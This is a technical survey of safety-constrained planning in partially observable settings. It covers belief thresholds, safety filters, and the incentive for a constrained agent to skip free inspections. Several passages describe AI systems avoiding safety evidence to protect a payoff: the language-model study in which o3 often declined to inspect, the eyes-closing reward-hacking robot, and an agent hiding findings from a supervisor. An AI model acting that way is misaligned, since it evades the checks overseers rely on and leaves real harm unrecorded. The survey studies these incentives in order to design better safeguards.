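Moss and colleagues tested the planner on aircraft collision avoidance, a LightDark problem where stopping outside the goal counts as a failure, and a carbon dioxide storage problem where any leak is a failure. They used the true simulated state to score failures and averaged the results over 100 runs.

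| Share of runs that failed | LightDark, target 0.01 | Collision avoidance, target 0.01 | CO₂ storage, target 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Search without the networks | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Action with the lowest estimated risk, one step ahead | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The full method came close to its target in all three problems, despite its many approximations. But one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, so the experiment can't confirm that the method meets a 1% target.

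It is surprising that a fixed threshold did so much worse than an adaptive one, since adaptation can only loosen the limit. A likely reason is that the planner multiplies the score of every action above the threshold by zero. When every action is above the threshold, all the scores are zero and the planner can't use them to choose a safer action.

The last row of the table shows that relying on the risk estimates alone can be unsafe. In LightDark, an agent that always took the action with the lowest estimated risk failed in 80% of runs. We would expect this if the agent was choosing actions whose risk the network had underestimated, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

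### Removing unsafe actions from the search

In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a network trained in simulation has an unknown error in the real world. Instead of using one, they apply a threshold to each belief in the search tree.

Ordinary tree search estimates the value of an action by averaging over everything the planner has tried after it, including unsafe actions the agent would not be allowed to take. Zhitnikov and Indelman delete an unsafe action as soon as they find it and remove its contribution from the values higher up the tree. They also check the belief after each move, both before and after the robot's next observation. The earlier check matters because the observation comes too late to prevent a collision during the move.

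The tree contains only safe actions throughout the search, so the guarantee holds even if the search stops before converging, unlike in methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. In simulations, the actions found were much safer than the baseline's, even when the search was very short.

This guarantee covers only the beliefs in the current tree. The planner samples possible observations, so the tree may omit a rare one that would reveal danger. The beliefs come from a particle filter, so the safety checks can't detect a hazard that no particle represents. More computation reduces both errors but can't correct a wrong model.

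### Guarding most of the particles

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, study robots that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. They use three controllers. A reference controller steers the robot's average estimated position towards the goal, a second gathers information about where the robot is, and a safety filter makes the smallest correction to their commands that keeps the robot safe.

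The filter records each particle's smallest distance from the unsafe region since the last observation, ranks the particles by this distance, and finds a command that keeps the safest ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ of them out of the region. With 1,000 particles and δ = 0.01, it protects 991 and may let the other nine enter. Conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranks of a sample to bound a new value, justifies this choice. If the particles and the true state are independent draws from the same distribution, the true state is at least as safe as the 991st-safest particle with probability at least 0.99.

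Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that particles are only approximately independent draws from the true belief, and that the approximation is poor when there are few of them. The filter also uses the same particles to choose a command and to check its safety, so the check isn't made on a fresh sample. A command that steers between the particles could be safe for all of them and still unsafe for the true state. This effect is probably small with thousands of particles and a simple command, but the proof doesn't account for it.

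The paper distinguishes safety at each moment from safety over a whole run more carefully than most. The filter limits the risk in each interval between two observations to δ, and Vahs and colleagues derive a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᴹ that the robot stays safe for M intervals. Multiplying the probabilities this way requires each interval to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ given that the robot has survived so far. When the state is hidden, this doesn't follow from the belief, as the case of one cracked pipe among 100 shows. Adding the risks gives a slightly weaker bound, 1 − Mδ, that doesn't need this condition.

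To limit the risk of a whole run of M intervals to Δ, the designer should set δ to 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/M). The formula printed in the paper, 1 − Δ^(1/M), is evidently a slip, because it would guarantee safety only with probability Δ. For 50 intervals and an overall risk of 1%, δ is about 0.0002, and conformal prediction needs about 5,000 particles, compared with 99 for δ = 0.01. This is feasible, since Vahs and colleagues used 8,000 on a real robot that had to find its position by bumping into walls.

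They ran 100 simulations of each of two problems and judged safety by the robot's true path. In their version of LightDark, the robot gets its most accurate observations right at the edge of the unsafe region. In Antenna, it measures its distance from an antenna. Each cell below gives the share of runs that stayed safe, then the share that also reached the goal.

| Controllers | LightDark | Antenna |
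|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 1.00; 0.51 | 0.37; 0.33 |
| Reference and safety filter | 1.00; 0.51 | 0.98; 0.05 |
| Reference and information gathering | 0.03; 0.03 | 0.41; 0.40 |
| All three | 1.00; 0.99 | 0.98; 0.95 |

The robot's safety depended on the filter. Without the filter, a robot that looked for information entered the unsafe region in 97% of LightDark runs. Two tree-search planners with a limit on expected cost succeeded in at most 56% of LightDark runs and never reached the goal in Antenna. The comparison with these planners is less informative because they were designed for a different problem, and Vahs and colleagues had to invent a reward and a cost for them.

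The robots were much safer than the guarantee required. With δ = 0.01, the formula guarantees a 61% chance of staying safe over 50 observations. In a third problem, Vahs and colleagues had to set δ to 0.1 because the robot wouldn't move otherwise. The guaranteed chance then falls to about 0.5% over a full run of ten seconds, with five observations a second, but between 87% and 97% of runs were safe, depending on the settings. The experiments are good evidence that the filter works on these problems, but the bound explains little of its success.

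### Predicting risk from recent history

All of these methods need a model to update the belief, but Liu and colleagues' controller does not. It summarises recent observations and actions and uses a learned predictor to estimate, for each possible action, the risk of a safety violation in the near future. It rules out actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold. If this rules out every action, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

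The prediction also affects how the controller ranks the remaining actions. Several networks estimate the long-term value of each action, and the controller combines the highest estimate Q⁺ with the lowest Q⁻:

Q(a) = (1 − ρ)Q⁺(a) + ρQ⁻(a)

where ρ is the predicted risk. The controller thus relies more on the pessimistic estimate when an action looks dangerous.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of the bound above. If the predictor's error is at most ε for every history and action at once, the true risk of the chosen action is at most the threshold plus ε, as long as some action's predicted risk meets the threshold. The condition must cover all actions because the controller chooses among them. The paper illustrates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an error of about 0.014 from 10,000 independent examples at 95% confidence. That figure applies to one probability fixed in advance,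 so it doesn't protect against an optimiser that searches for underestimates.

In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, a controller sets insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose, but nothing measures meals being absorbed or earlier insulin taking effect. The controller chooses a dose every three minutes using a 24-minute memory, with a risk threshold of 0.25. It was trained for a month on each of ten adult and ten adolescent patients, then tested for two weeks.

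Under the new controller, adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target range, compared with 77.3% under PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no safety limit, and 74.4% under a planner that used beliefs. The new controller took about a tenth of the belief planner's computing time. But adults spent 4.2% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, the danger that the paper's theory is about, compared with 2.2% under PPO. PPO left glucose too high more often. Among adolescents, the new controller did better than PPO on both measures. Results varied widely between patients, and separate hard-coded rules stopped insulin when glucose was clearly too low, so the results don't show how much the risk predictor contributed.

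It is also unclear whether these figures refer to the true state. The simulator produces both the patient's actual glucose and a sensor reading, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which they used to measure time below 70. The two are the same in their theory, because the main analysis assumes a noiseless sensor.

In Safety Gym, the simulator calculates costs from what actually happens. On a task of reaching goals among hazards, the new controller reduced the average cost from PPO's 110 to 37, while the reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4. On a task of moving in a circle, the cost fell from 278 to 106 and the reward from 25.2 to 10.9. The controller had the highest ratio of reward to cost on both tasks, but its costs were still above 25, the usual limit in this benchmark. Some methods on the first task had much lower costs but almost no reward.

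Liu and colleagues also compared the glucose predictor's output with a risk score calculated afterwards from the next glucose response. The two had a correlation of 0.998 and agreed 98% of the time on which side of the threshold an action fell. However, the later score used the controller's own risk formula, and they acknowledge that it is not an independent clinical standard. The check shows that the predictor can anticipate the formula's result, but a score of 0.25 might correspond to harm in 5% of cases or in 50%. A direct test would group the doses the controller chose by predicted risk and count how often the patient's true glucose then fell too low.

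## When does a constrained agent gain by not looking?

A belief threshold permits or forbids an action based on the agent's current beliefs, which the agent can influence by choosing what to observe. If an inspection might lead to a belief that forbids a profitable action, the agent may do better to skip the inspection. Information avoidance means declining a free observation because acting on it, or having it on record, would tighten the constraint. This is surprising in an optimal agent, because in ordinary decision theory free information can't make a decision maker worse off.

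### Why free information is normally harmless

The statistician David Blackwell proved the standard result in 1953. Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, restate it for a decision maker who has a prior π over the possible states and a utility function U, receives a signal, and then picks an action from a fixed set. An information system P is a table of probabilities with one row for each state, and each row gives the chance of every signal in that state. P is more informative than Q if there is another table of probabilities R such that

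Q = PR

Q's signal is therefore P's signal with noise added, where Rₖⱼ is the chance that the noise turns signal k into signal j. Let V(P, π, U) be the expected utility of a decision maker who makes the best use of P's signal. By Blackwell's theorem, P is more informative than Q if and only if V(P, π, U) ≥ V(Q, π, U) for every π and U.

The 80% inspection is equivalent to a perfect inspection whose result is misreported one time in five, so the perfect inspection is more informative. Suppose the operator has no safety limit but pays a fine of 50 for each leak. After fines, the operator earns an average of 5 without an inspection, 7.44 with the 80% inspection and 9.4 with a perfect one. With neither a limit nor a fine, the operator runs every pipe and earns 10 in all three cases, so the information neither helps nor hurts.

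A signal does no damage because the operator can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) builds this into its definition of a signal's value, which is the best result from any policy that may respond to the signal minus the best result from any policy that takes the same action regardless. The difference can't be negative as long as the policies that may respond include those that don't. This holds even for a cautious agent that is unsure of the probabilities and ranks policies by their worst-case expected benefit.

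### Which limits take away the option to ignore

Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent can still ignore what it learns. If a policy meets the limit without an inspection, the agent can inspect and then act exactly as it would have without inspecting. The harm is just as likely as before, so the expected cost from the starting belief is unchanged and the policy still meets the limit. The same argument applies to a chance constraint evaluated from the start.

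Under an almost-sure constraint, an action that is harmless in every state the agent considers possible remains harmless after an observation rules out some of those states. A shield based on belief support therefore never forbids a previously allowed action because of what the agent observes.

A belief threshold does not have this property. The belief before an inspection is an average of the beliefs that could follow it, so an informative inspection always has some possible result that raises the estimated risk of running the pipe. The belief before the inspection can therefore meet the threshold even if one of the beliefs that could follow does not. A recursive constraint has the same problem, because it applies separately after each result.

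Sulganik and Zilcha's model covers cases like this. The set of actions the decision maker may take is B(P, yⱼ), which depends on the signal yⱼ and on the information system that produced it. One of their examples is a manager who learns something about the firm's prospects and is then barred from trading its shares by the rules on insider dealing. The value of information becomes

V*(P, π, U) = Σⱼ qⱼ · max over a in B(P, yⱼ) of Σᵢ πᵢ(yⱼ) u(a, sᵢ)

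where qⱼ is the probability of signal yⱼ, and πᵢ(yⱼ) is the probability of state sᵢ once the signal has arrived. Sulganik and Zilcha mention that the permitted set could be a function of the posterior alone, which is what a belief threshold makes it, but they keep the more general form.

Information can hurt an agent without leaving it fewer actions. Sulganik and Zilcha show this with an example in which two states are equally likely and the agent has either full information or none.

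| Signal | Permitted with full information | Permitted with no information |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | a₁, a₂ | a₂ |
| y₂ | a₃, a₄ | a₄ |

With full information, signal y₁ means state 1 and y₂ means state 2. With no information, each signal is equally likely in both states. Action a₂ gives a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, and a₄ does the reverse. The other two actions give no reward in the states where the agent may use them.

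The fully informed agent earns nothing, even though it has more actions to choose from after either signal. It may take a₂ only after y₁, when the state is 1 and a₂ is worthless, and it may take a₄ only when a₄ is worthless. The uninformed agent takes whichever action the signal allows. That action has value half the time, so the agent earns 0.5 on average.

So comparing the permitted sets signal by signal isn't enough. Sulganik and Zilcha prove that more information never hurts if, for every pair of signals with Rₖⱼ > 0,

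B(Q, yⱼ) ⊆ B(P, yₖ)

Any action allowed after a coarse signal must stay allowed after every finer signal that could have produced it. An agent with the finer signal can then add the noise itself and is always allowed to act as if it had received only the coarse one. The two-state example violates this condition because either fine signal could have produced the coarse y₁, but a₂, which is allowed after the coarse y₁, is forbidden after the fine y₂.

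Suppose a belief threshold permits an action with some positive risk, and the agent can make a perfect inspection. The inspection may show that the action will certainly cause harm, and the threshold then forbids it. So for perfect inspections, the condition holds only if every permitted action has zero risk, which is an almost-sure constraint. Any more tolerant threshold can give the agent a reason not to look.

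### The pipe at a limit of 0.1

In the pipe example, the agent gains by not looking when the risk limit is 0.1, which equals the risk of running a pipe without inspecting it. Each table cell gives the average reward per job, followed by the probability of harm.

| Limit of 0.1 applies to | No inspection | 80% inspection | Perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true-state cost from the start | 10; 0.1 | 10; 0.1 | 10; 0.1 |
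| Belief threshold, or recursive constraint | 10; 0.1 | 8.44; 0.02 | 9.4; 0 |

Under the limit in the first row, the operator can run every pipe whatever the inspection finds, so it makes no difference whether the operator looks. Under the limits in the second row, an operator who hasn't inspected may still run every pipe. An operator who has carried out a perfect inspection must take the detour for the one pipe in ten that is cracked, which lowers average earnings by 0.6 and removes all the harm. The operator gains nothing from reducing the harm below the limit, so the best policy is not to inspect. The 80% inspection is even less attractive, because its false alarms also force detours around sound pipes. (The rover in the cave had the same motive for not taking a reading of tunnel A.)

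These figures are derived from the definitions, not from experiments. Someone may well have published an equivalent calculation for constrained POMDPs, since it is simple, but the established versions of the argument come from economics and operations research.

The size of the incentive depends on the prior risk p and the threshold δ. With a perfect inspection the operator earns 10 − 6p. Without one, the operator earns 10 if p is at most δ and 4 if it is higher. A perfect inspection is therefore worth

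- −6p if p ≤ δ
- 6(1 − p) if p > δ

At δ = 0.1, the value jumps from −0.6 to about 5.4 as the prior risk passes the threshold. This can perversely lead to more leaks in safer pipes than in riskier ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and an operator is responsible for 1,000 pipes that are each cracked with probability 0.04 and another 1,000 with probability 0.06. The operator inspects all the riskier pipes and causes no leaks there, but inspects none of the safer ones and causes about 40.

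Over several jobs, a belief threshold and a recursive constraint give different incentives. Suppose the operator has ten jobs on the same pipe and can make one perfect inspection at any time. Under a belief threshold of 0.1, the operator never inspects, earns 100, and causes one leak on average. Inspecting at the start would earn 94 and cause no leaks.

An operator loses more by not looking under a recursive constraint with a total limit of 0.1, because one run without an inspection uses up the whole allowance. An operator who never looks can then run the pipe only once and earns 46. Inspecting first raises earnings to 94, with no expected leaks. Running the pipe once, inspecting it, and running it nine more times if it is sound earns 94.6, with an expected 0.1 leaks. The running bound counts 0.1 for the first run whatever the inspection later shows, so the operator takes that profitable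 risk before inspecting.

### When only recorded harm counts

An expected-cost constraint protects against avoiding information only if the cost depends on the true state. Suppose a company charges the operator for a leak only when an inspection report on file shows the crack. An operator who never inspects is never charged, however many pipes leak. Even if recorded cost is limited to zero, this operator can run every pipe and earn 10, while one who inspects perfectly earns 9.4.

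Blackwell's argument fails here because inspecting raises the recorded cost of carrying on as before. Running every pipe has a recorded cost of zero without an inspection and 0.1 after a perfect one. If the limit is 0.1, both are allowed and the operator is indifferent. The operator has a reason not to inspect if the limit is tighter or if there is a fine for each recorded leak.

A well-known example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has the same structure. A cleaning robot tries to reach a state in which it sees no mess, and it can do this by closing its eyes, which leaves the office as dirty as before. The paper uses the robot to illustrate reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. A limit on the number of messes the robot sees would fail for the same reason.

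The operator's motive is similar under a belief threshold and under a limit on recorded cost, but the designer's mistake is different. Under the belief threshold, the operator's estimate is honest. The risk really is 0.1, and the designer said that 0.1 was acceptable. Under the limit on recorded cost, the operator is charged nothing for a risk of 0.1, and would still be charged nothing if nine pipes in ten were cracked. (An agent that looks and then withholds its findings from a human supervisor can produce the same empty record.)

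### Blau's dilemma

Researchers in operations research argued about information avoidance long before anyone applied it to learning agents. Their subject was chance-constrained programming, a method of planning in which some requirement, such as meeting demand, must hold with at least a stated probability. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example with the result

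0 > EVSI > EVPI

EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as a survey or an imperfect test, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Both were negative, and EVPI was lower than EVSI. Blackwell's theorem rules out both results for a decision maker whose options are fixed.

A different inspection of the pipe reproduces Blau's ordering. Suppose the inspection never gives a false alarm but misses half of all cracks, and the belief threshold is 0.1. An alarm forces a detour in 5% of jobs. After a clear result, the chance of a crack is about 0.053, so the operator may run the pipe. Average earnings are 9.7, so this inspection is worth −0.3, compared with −0.6 for the perfect one. The operator prefers the inspection that misses cracks because it rules out fewer profitable runs.

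Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, defended the method, which they had helped to found. They separated the two parts of the supposed dilemma and complained that Blau only sketched his broad philosophical objections. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, published in the same journal a few years later, was much harsher. It found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints took the necessary care, and called the approach seriously deficient as a modelling technique.

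In 1985 Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by replacing the constraint with a utility function, which gave information a sensible value. LaValle objected, in his 1987 *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one. Jagannathan's result therefore doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

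LaValle's objection seems right, and the pipe example shows why. An operator who can't inspect will run every pipe under either a fine of 20 per leak or a belief threshold of 0.1. A perfect inspection raises average earnings after fines from 8 to 9.4 under the fine, but lowers average earnings from 10 to 9.4 under the threshold. No other fine would reproduce this loss, because Blackwell's theorem implies that a free inspection can't hurt the operator under any fine.

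Blau's result therefore follows from a limit that applies again once the information has arrived, so a better calculation would not remove it.

### When a limit makes the agent look

The same kind of limit can also encourage an agent to gather information. At a threshold of 0.05, for example, a perfect inspection of the pipe is worth 5.4, because an operator who hasn't inspected it must always take the detour. In general, agents have a reason to look when the limit forbids their preferred action given what they already know.

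Williams, Torshizi and Tokekar (2024), in *When to Localize?*, studied this question for an underwater vehicle that loses track of its position as it moves and can recover it by surfacing for a satellite fix. Surfacing takes time and risks a collision with ships, so the vehicle should surface as rarely as possible while keeping the probability of failure below a limit. The planner was the tree search with a Lagrange multiplier that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. It represented the vehicle's belief with 1,000 particles and allowed at most 10% of them to enter a failure region.

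Williams and colleagues compared the planner with the limit to ordinary POMCP, which has no limit, over 100 runs on each of three maps. On a map with a tunnel and shipping lanes, POMCP never surfaced. The planner with the limit surfaced often before the first shipping lane and after the last, but avoided surfacing between them. It kept the average share of failed particles below 10% on the other two maps but exceeded the limit in the tunnel, probably because the vehicle had to make 12 or more moves in a row without a fix. POMCP far exceeded the limit on all three maps.

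We can't attribute the whole difference to the limit, because the two planners also had different rewards. POMCP lost 10 points for hitting something and 5 for surfacing, while the constrained planner lost 100 and 3. Williams and colleagues suggest that POMCP's small penalty for failure may explain why it took more risks. A planner without a limit might also have surfaced if it had used the constrained planner's rewards.

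A requirement to be confident gives an agent an even more direct reason to look. *Constrained Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must identify something and succeeds only when its belief is strong enough. In one example, a doctor must decide which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. The doctor may diagnose disease 1 when the belief in it reaches 0.8, and disease 2 when the belief in it reaches 0.7. The total cost of treatment must be at most 10, and the patient must not reach the late stage of the disease.

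The doctor learns from how the patient responds. The second treatment has a cost of 5 for a patient in the early stage. The illness advances to the middle stage with probability 0.4 if the patient has disease 1, and 0.1 if the patient has disease 2. Overall, the patient gets worse with probability 0.25, and if this happens, the doctor's belief in disease 1 rises to 0.8, which is just enough for a diagnosis. If the patient doesn't get worse, the belief in disease 2 rises only to 0.6, and the doctor can still incur a cost of 5 to gather further evidence. Neither the first treatment nor simple observation can produce a diagnosis in one step. However, the limits do not always favour learning, because the second treatment reveals disease 1 only when it fails to stop the illness from advancing.

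Wu and colleagues also give an example in which the designer wants the agent to avoid learning something. A streaming service shows advertisements to find out whether a viewer is interested in the current programme, and needs to be at least 80% confident either way. It must never become more than 75% confident of the viewer's gender. An advertisement that would reveal both is therefore unacceptable, even if the service never acts on what it learns about gender. Because the knowledge itself is the harm here, a limit on belief restricts the harm directly, whereas in the pipe example it only stands in for a limit on leaks.

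### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to have trained agents under a belief threshold or a limit on recorded cost and then measured whether they stopped looking. The nearest evidence comes from prompting language models. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch scored zero.

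One experiment used 50 scenarios to separate the cost of inspecting from the consequences of knowing what the inspection reveals. The figures are the share of trials in which each model chose to inspect.

| What inspecting involved | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no further duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty to fix problems and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
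| Free, with a duty to fix problems but no cancellation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Cost of 60 points, no further duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

o3's behaviour resembles the pipe operator's. It always looked when it could ignore what it found, and usually declined when looking might cancel the launch. A duty to fix problems had much less effect by itself, so o3 seems to have avoided looking to protect the payoff rather than to stay ignorant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not avoid the evidence when it was free.

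However, the result depends on the wording. In another version of Tafveez's main experiment, the models were warned that asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review and might lead to cancellation. Three of the models inspected almost every time, and o3 inspected more often than when seeing the evidence meant losing many points. Tafveez suggests that this wording makes inspection look like normal procedure. Also, some of the 50 scenarios were chosen because models had often skipped the inspection before, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often o3 would decline to inspect in general.

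The models also differed from an optimal constrained agent in how they responded to risk. For the pipe operator, the value of an inspection can change sign when the prior risk rises slightly. In the main experiment, raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed each model's inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. The problem's severity mattered far more. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of trials when the problem would be negligible and in 89% when it would be serious.

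None of the models' explanations for skipping an inspection received the label "strategic ignorance". This is weak evidence about their motives, because the labelling rules gave priority to expected value whenever an explanation compared payoffs, and every prompt included payoffs. Drawing conclusions about trained agents from any of these results would be risky, because the models had no enforced safety limit and each prompt explicitly offered them the choice to look.

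### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to make the inspection compulsory. Under a belief threshold of 0.1, an operator who must carry out a perfect inspection earns 9.4 and causes no harm, as the designer presumably wanted. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.1, a compulsory inspection changes nothing, because the operator can ignore the result and run the pipe.

Requiring an agent to look is a poor rule when looking is itself dangerous. Williams and colleagues included simple planners that surfaced after every one, two or three moves, wherever the vehicle was. On the maps with shipping lanes, these planners would surface among the ships and fail. A rule that exempts dangerous moments has to specify which moments are dangerous, and this may depend on the hidden state.

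An agent can also comply with the rule by choosing an inspection too inaccurate to push its belief past the threshold. Suppose pipes are cracked with probability 0.05 and the threshold is 0.1. If the inspection is right two times in three, an alarm raises the belief to only 0.095, so the operator can inspect every pipe and still run them all. A designer who makes inspection compulsory must therefore also specify how accurate it has to be.

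Another approach is to judge the agent's next action, if it declines an inspection, by the worst belief the inspection could have produced. For a perfect inspection of the pipe, that belief is 1, and for the 80% inspection it is 0.31. Both are above 0.1, so an operator who hasn't looked has to take the detour and earns only 4. Inspecting is now better in both cases.

This remedy works because an agent that hasn't looked may take an action only if it would be allowed after every possible result, which is Sulganik and Zilcha's sufficient condition. Under that condition, a free inspection can never make the agent worse off. Sulganik and Zilcha also use a similar restriction for a decision maker who doesn't know which of two information systems will be available and so may use only the actions allowed under both.

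But the rule can be far too strict. If a perfect inspection costs 7, inspecting earns 2.4 on average, so the operator takes the detour every time, even though the designer was willing to accept a 10% risk. And if the rule covers every conceivable test, the threshold becomes an almost-sure constraint, because almost every hazard has some test that would reveal it with certainty. It makes more sense to apply the pessimistic charge only to inspections that are cheap and available.

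*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to rewards. It studies agents that sometimes can't observe their rewards, for example because a human supervisor has gone home. The agent's objective still counts the true reward, because the supervisor's absence doesn't change the task. If a reward can never be observed, the agent assumes it is the worst possible. In one example, an agent can move up to reach gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it can never observe. It learns to choose the gold, even though there may be treasure on the left.

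Kazemipour and colleagues found that pessimism could discourage the agent from trying actions only because their rewards were hard to observe, so they added a second procedure that makes the agent seek out every reward it can observe. This is close to combining a pessimistic charge with compulsory inspection. The method doesn't transfer directly to hidden harm, because their agents can always see the state and have no separate safety limit. But it suggests that a pessimistic charge needs something else to make the agent explore.

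The designer can also reward the agent for looking. *Monitored* problems of this kind include a separate reward for how the agent interacts with the monitor, and *Beyond Optimism* (2024) notes that this reward need not be negative. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner likewise allows a weighted reward for information alongside its constraint on beliefs. For the pipe at a limit of 0.1, a bonus just over 0.6 would make the operator carry out a perfect inspection, but the 80% inspection would need more than 1.56. The right bonus depends on the inspection's accuracy and the prior risk, the same difficulty as with fines.

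Limiting the expected true-state cost from the start removes the incentive to avoid looking, without any of these adjustments. The drawback is that the operator runs some pipes even after an alarm.

Adding a belief threshold does not solve this. Suppose the average limit is 0.05 and the operator must also keep to a belief threshold of 0.1. The threshold forbids running a pipe after an alarm from the 80% inspection. But the operator can skip the inspection in three jobs out of eight, run those pipes at a belief of 0.1, and inspect the other five. This earns 9.025 and causes harm with probability 0.05, the same as under the average limit alone. The coin toss now comes before the inspection instead of after the alarm. The threshold stops the operator from knowingly taking a large risk, but it does not reduce total harm here because the operator can take the same risk unknowingly by skipping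 inspections.

The combination does work if the operator can't randomize within a single job. Running without an inspection has an expected cost of 0.1, which exceeds the average limit, so the operator always inspects. A recursive limit of 0.05 has the same effect even if the operator can flip a coin, because the limit applies again after the flip. Both methods require a limit below the risk of running without an inspection. If the operator has many pipes, the risk for some may be below any limit the designer is willing to set.

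Any limit on true-state cost also needs a measurement that the agent can't influence. A company that has only inspection reports could send an outside auditor to a random tenth of all jobs and count each leak found as ten. The expected charge then equals the true expected cost, so the operator can no longer reduce it just by avoiding inspections. But the estimate is noisy. If the operator runs every pipe in 100 jobs, ten leaks occur on average, but the auditor has a 37% chance of finding none.

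## What can be guaranteed when the agent must learn the limit from experience?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a known model. Suppose nobody knows how often pipes crack or how reliable the inspection is, but a gauge measures the water lost on every job. The operator could then use trial and error to learn when running a pipe does too much harm. In October 2026, Zaccaria and colleagues published what they believe is the first guarantee for this situation that covers both reward and cost after a finite amount of training. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to learn to act well in an unknown POMDP grows exponentially, so their theorem requires an extra assumption about how quickly the past stops mattering.

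### A window in place of the history

An agent that learns from experience has to meet the same situation many times, but a full history never repeats, because it grows at every step. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore keep only a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treat each possible window as a state. This turns the constrained POMDP into a constrained MDP with finitely many states. They calculate a belief for each window as if the episode had begun where the window begins, and define the cost of an action in that window as its average cost under that belief.

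The belief is wrong whenever something before the window still matters. A condition called filter stability limits this error. When two agents whose different pasts have given them different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the condition requires the total variation distance between their beliefs to shrink by at least a fixed proportion κ. This must hold for all pasts, actions and observations. After l shared steps, the distance is at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

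The idea predates its use with safety limits. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) showed that the reward an agent loses by using a window depends mainly on filter stability, and *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) added a learning algorithm. According to *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026), guarantees for windows seem hopeless without filter stability, because important information could lie arbitrarily far back.

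The pipe fails the test because an alarm can move two beliefs further apart. Suppose one operator has had an alarm and puts the probability of a crack at 0.31, while another has had a clear result and puts it at 0.027. If both now get an alarm, their beliefs rise to 0.64 and 0.10, so the distance between them grows from 0.28 to 0.54. The pipe would pass if it changed often enough. If a crew replaced it with probability 0.8 before each inspection, and one new pipe in ten was cracked, the distance would shrink by at least 48% at every step. With a replacement probability of 0.5, an alarm could still move two beliefs further apart.

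*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* names noisy observations as another possible source of filter stability. Noise doesn't help with a pipe that never changes, though. If the inspection were a coin toss, the two operators would stay 0.28 apart for ever. Zaccaria and colleagues cite a sufficient condition that fits the pipe better, in which the state has to mix quickly relative to the information that observations carry. (Their results also extend to a weaker condition, under which beliefs only have to converge over several steps.)

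### How long the window has to be

If every cost lies between 0 and 1, Zaccaria and colleagues show that the expected total cost of any window policy in the simplified model differs from its true expected total by at most

ε(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. The numerator comes from the belief, which is off by at most (1 − κ)ˡ. This distorts both the immediate cost and the prediction of the next observation. An error in the prediction matters in proportion to the cost still to come, which can be as high as 1 / (1 − γ), and that gives the first factor in the denominator. The second appears because the agent makes the error again at every later step. The same bound holds for reward.

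Suppose γ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10, and the designer wants an error of at most 0.1. The last column gives the number of full windows for an agent with five possible observations and four actions.

| κ | Window length l | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 11 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 | 73 | about 5 × 10⁹⁵ |

Looking further ahead lengthens the window much less than slow forgetting does. Raising γ to 0.99 at κ = 0.5 increases it only from 11 steps to 18. Slow forgetting makes the method impractical, at least when the algorithm stores a separate entry for every window, as this one does.

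The designer can also use the formula to correct for the error. A policy that satisfies a limit ĉ in the window model may have a true cost of up to ĉ + ε(l). If the designer instead sets the limit in the window model to ĉ − ε(l), every policy that satisfies it has a true cost of at most ĉ. For example, if the true cost must not exceed 0.692 and the error is 0.1, the limit in the window model should be 0.592.

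This works only if some policy is cautious enough. Zaccaria and colleagues require one whose true cost is more than 2ε(l) below the original limit. Tightening the limit uses up ε(l) of that margin, and the cautious policy's cost may appear higher by another ε(l) when it has to act on windows.

### Learning a policy and a price

The algorithm starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and a price of cost λ of zero. It then repeats three operations for K rounds:

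1. Estimate, for every window and action, the future reward minus λ times the future cost. Also estimate the policy's expected total cost from the start.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the first estimate for that action and η is a small step size. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
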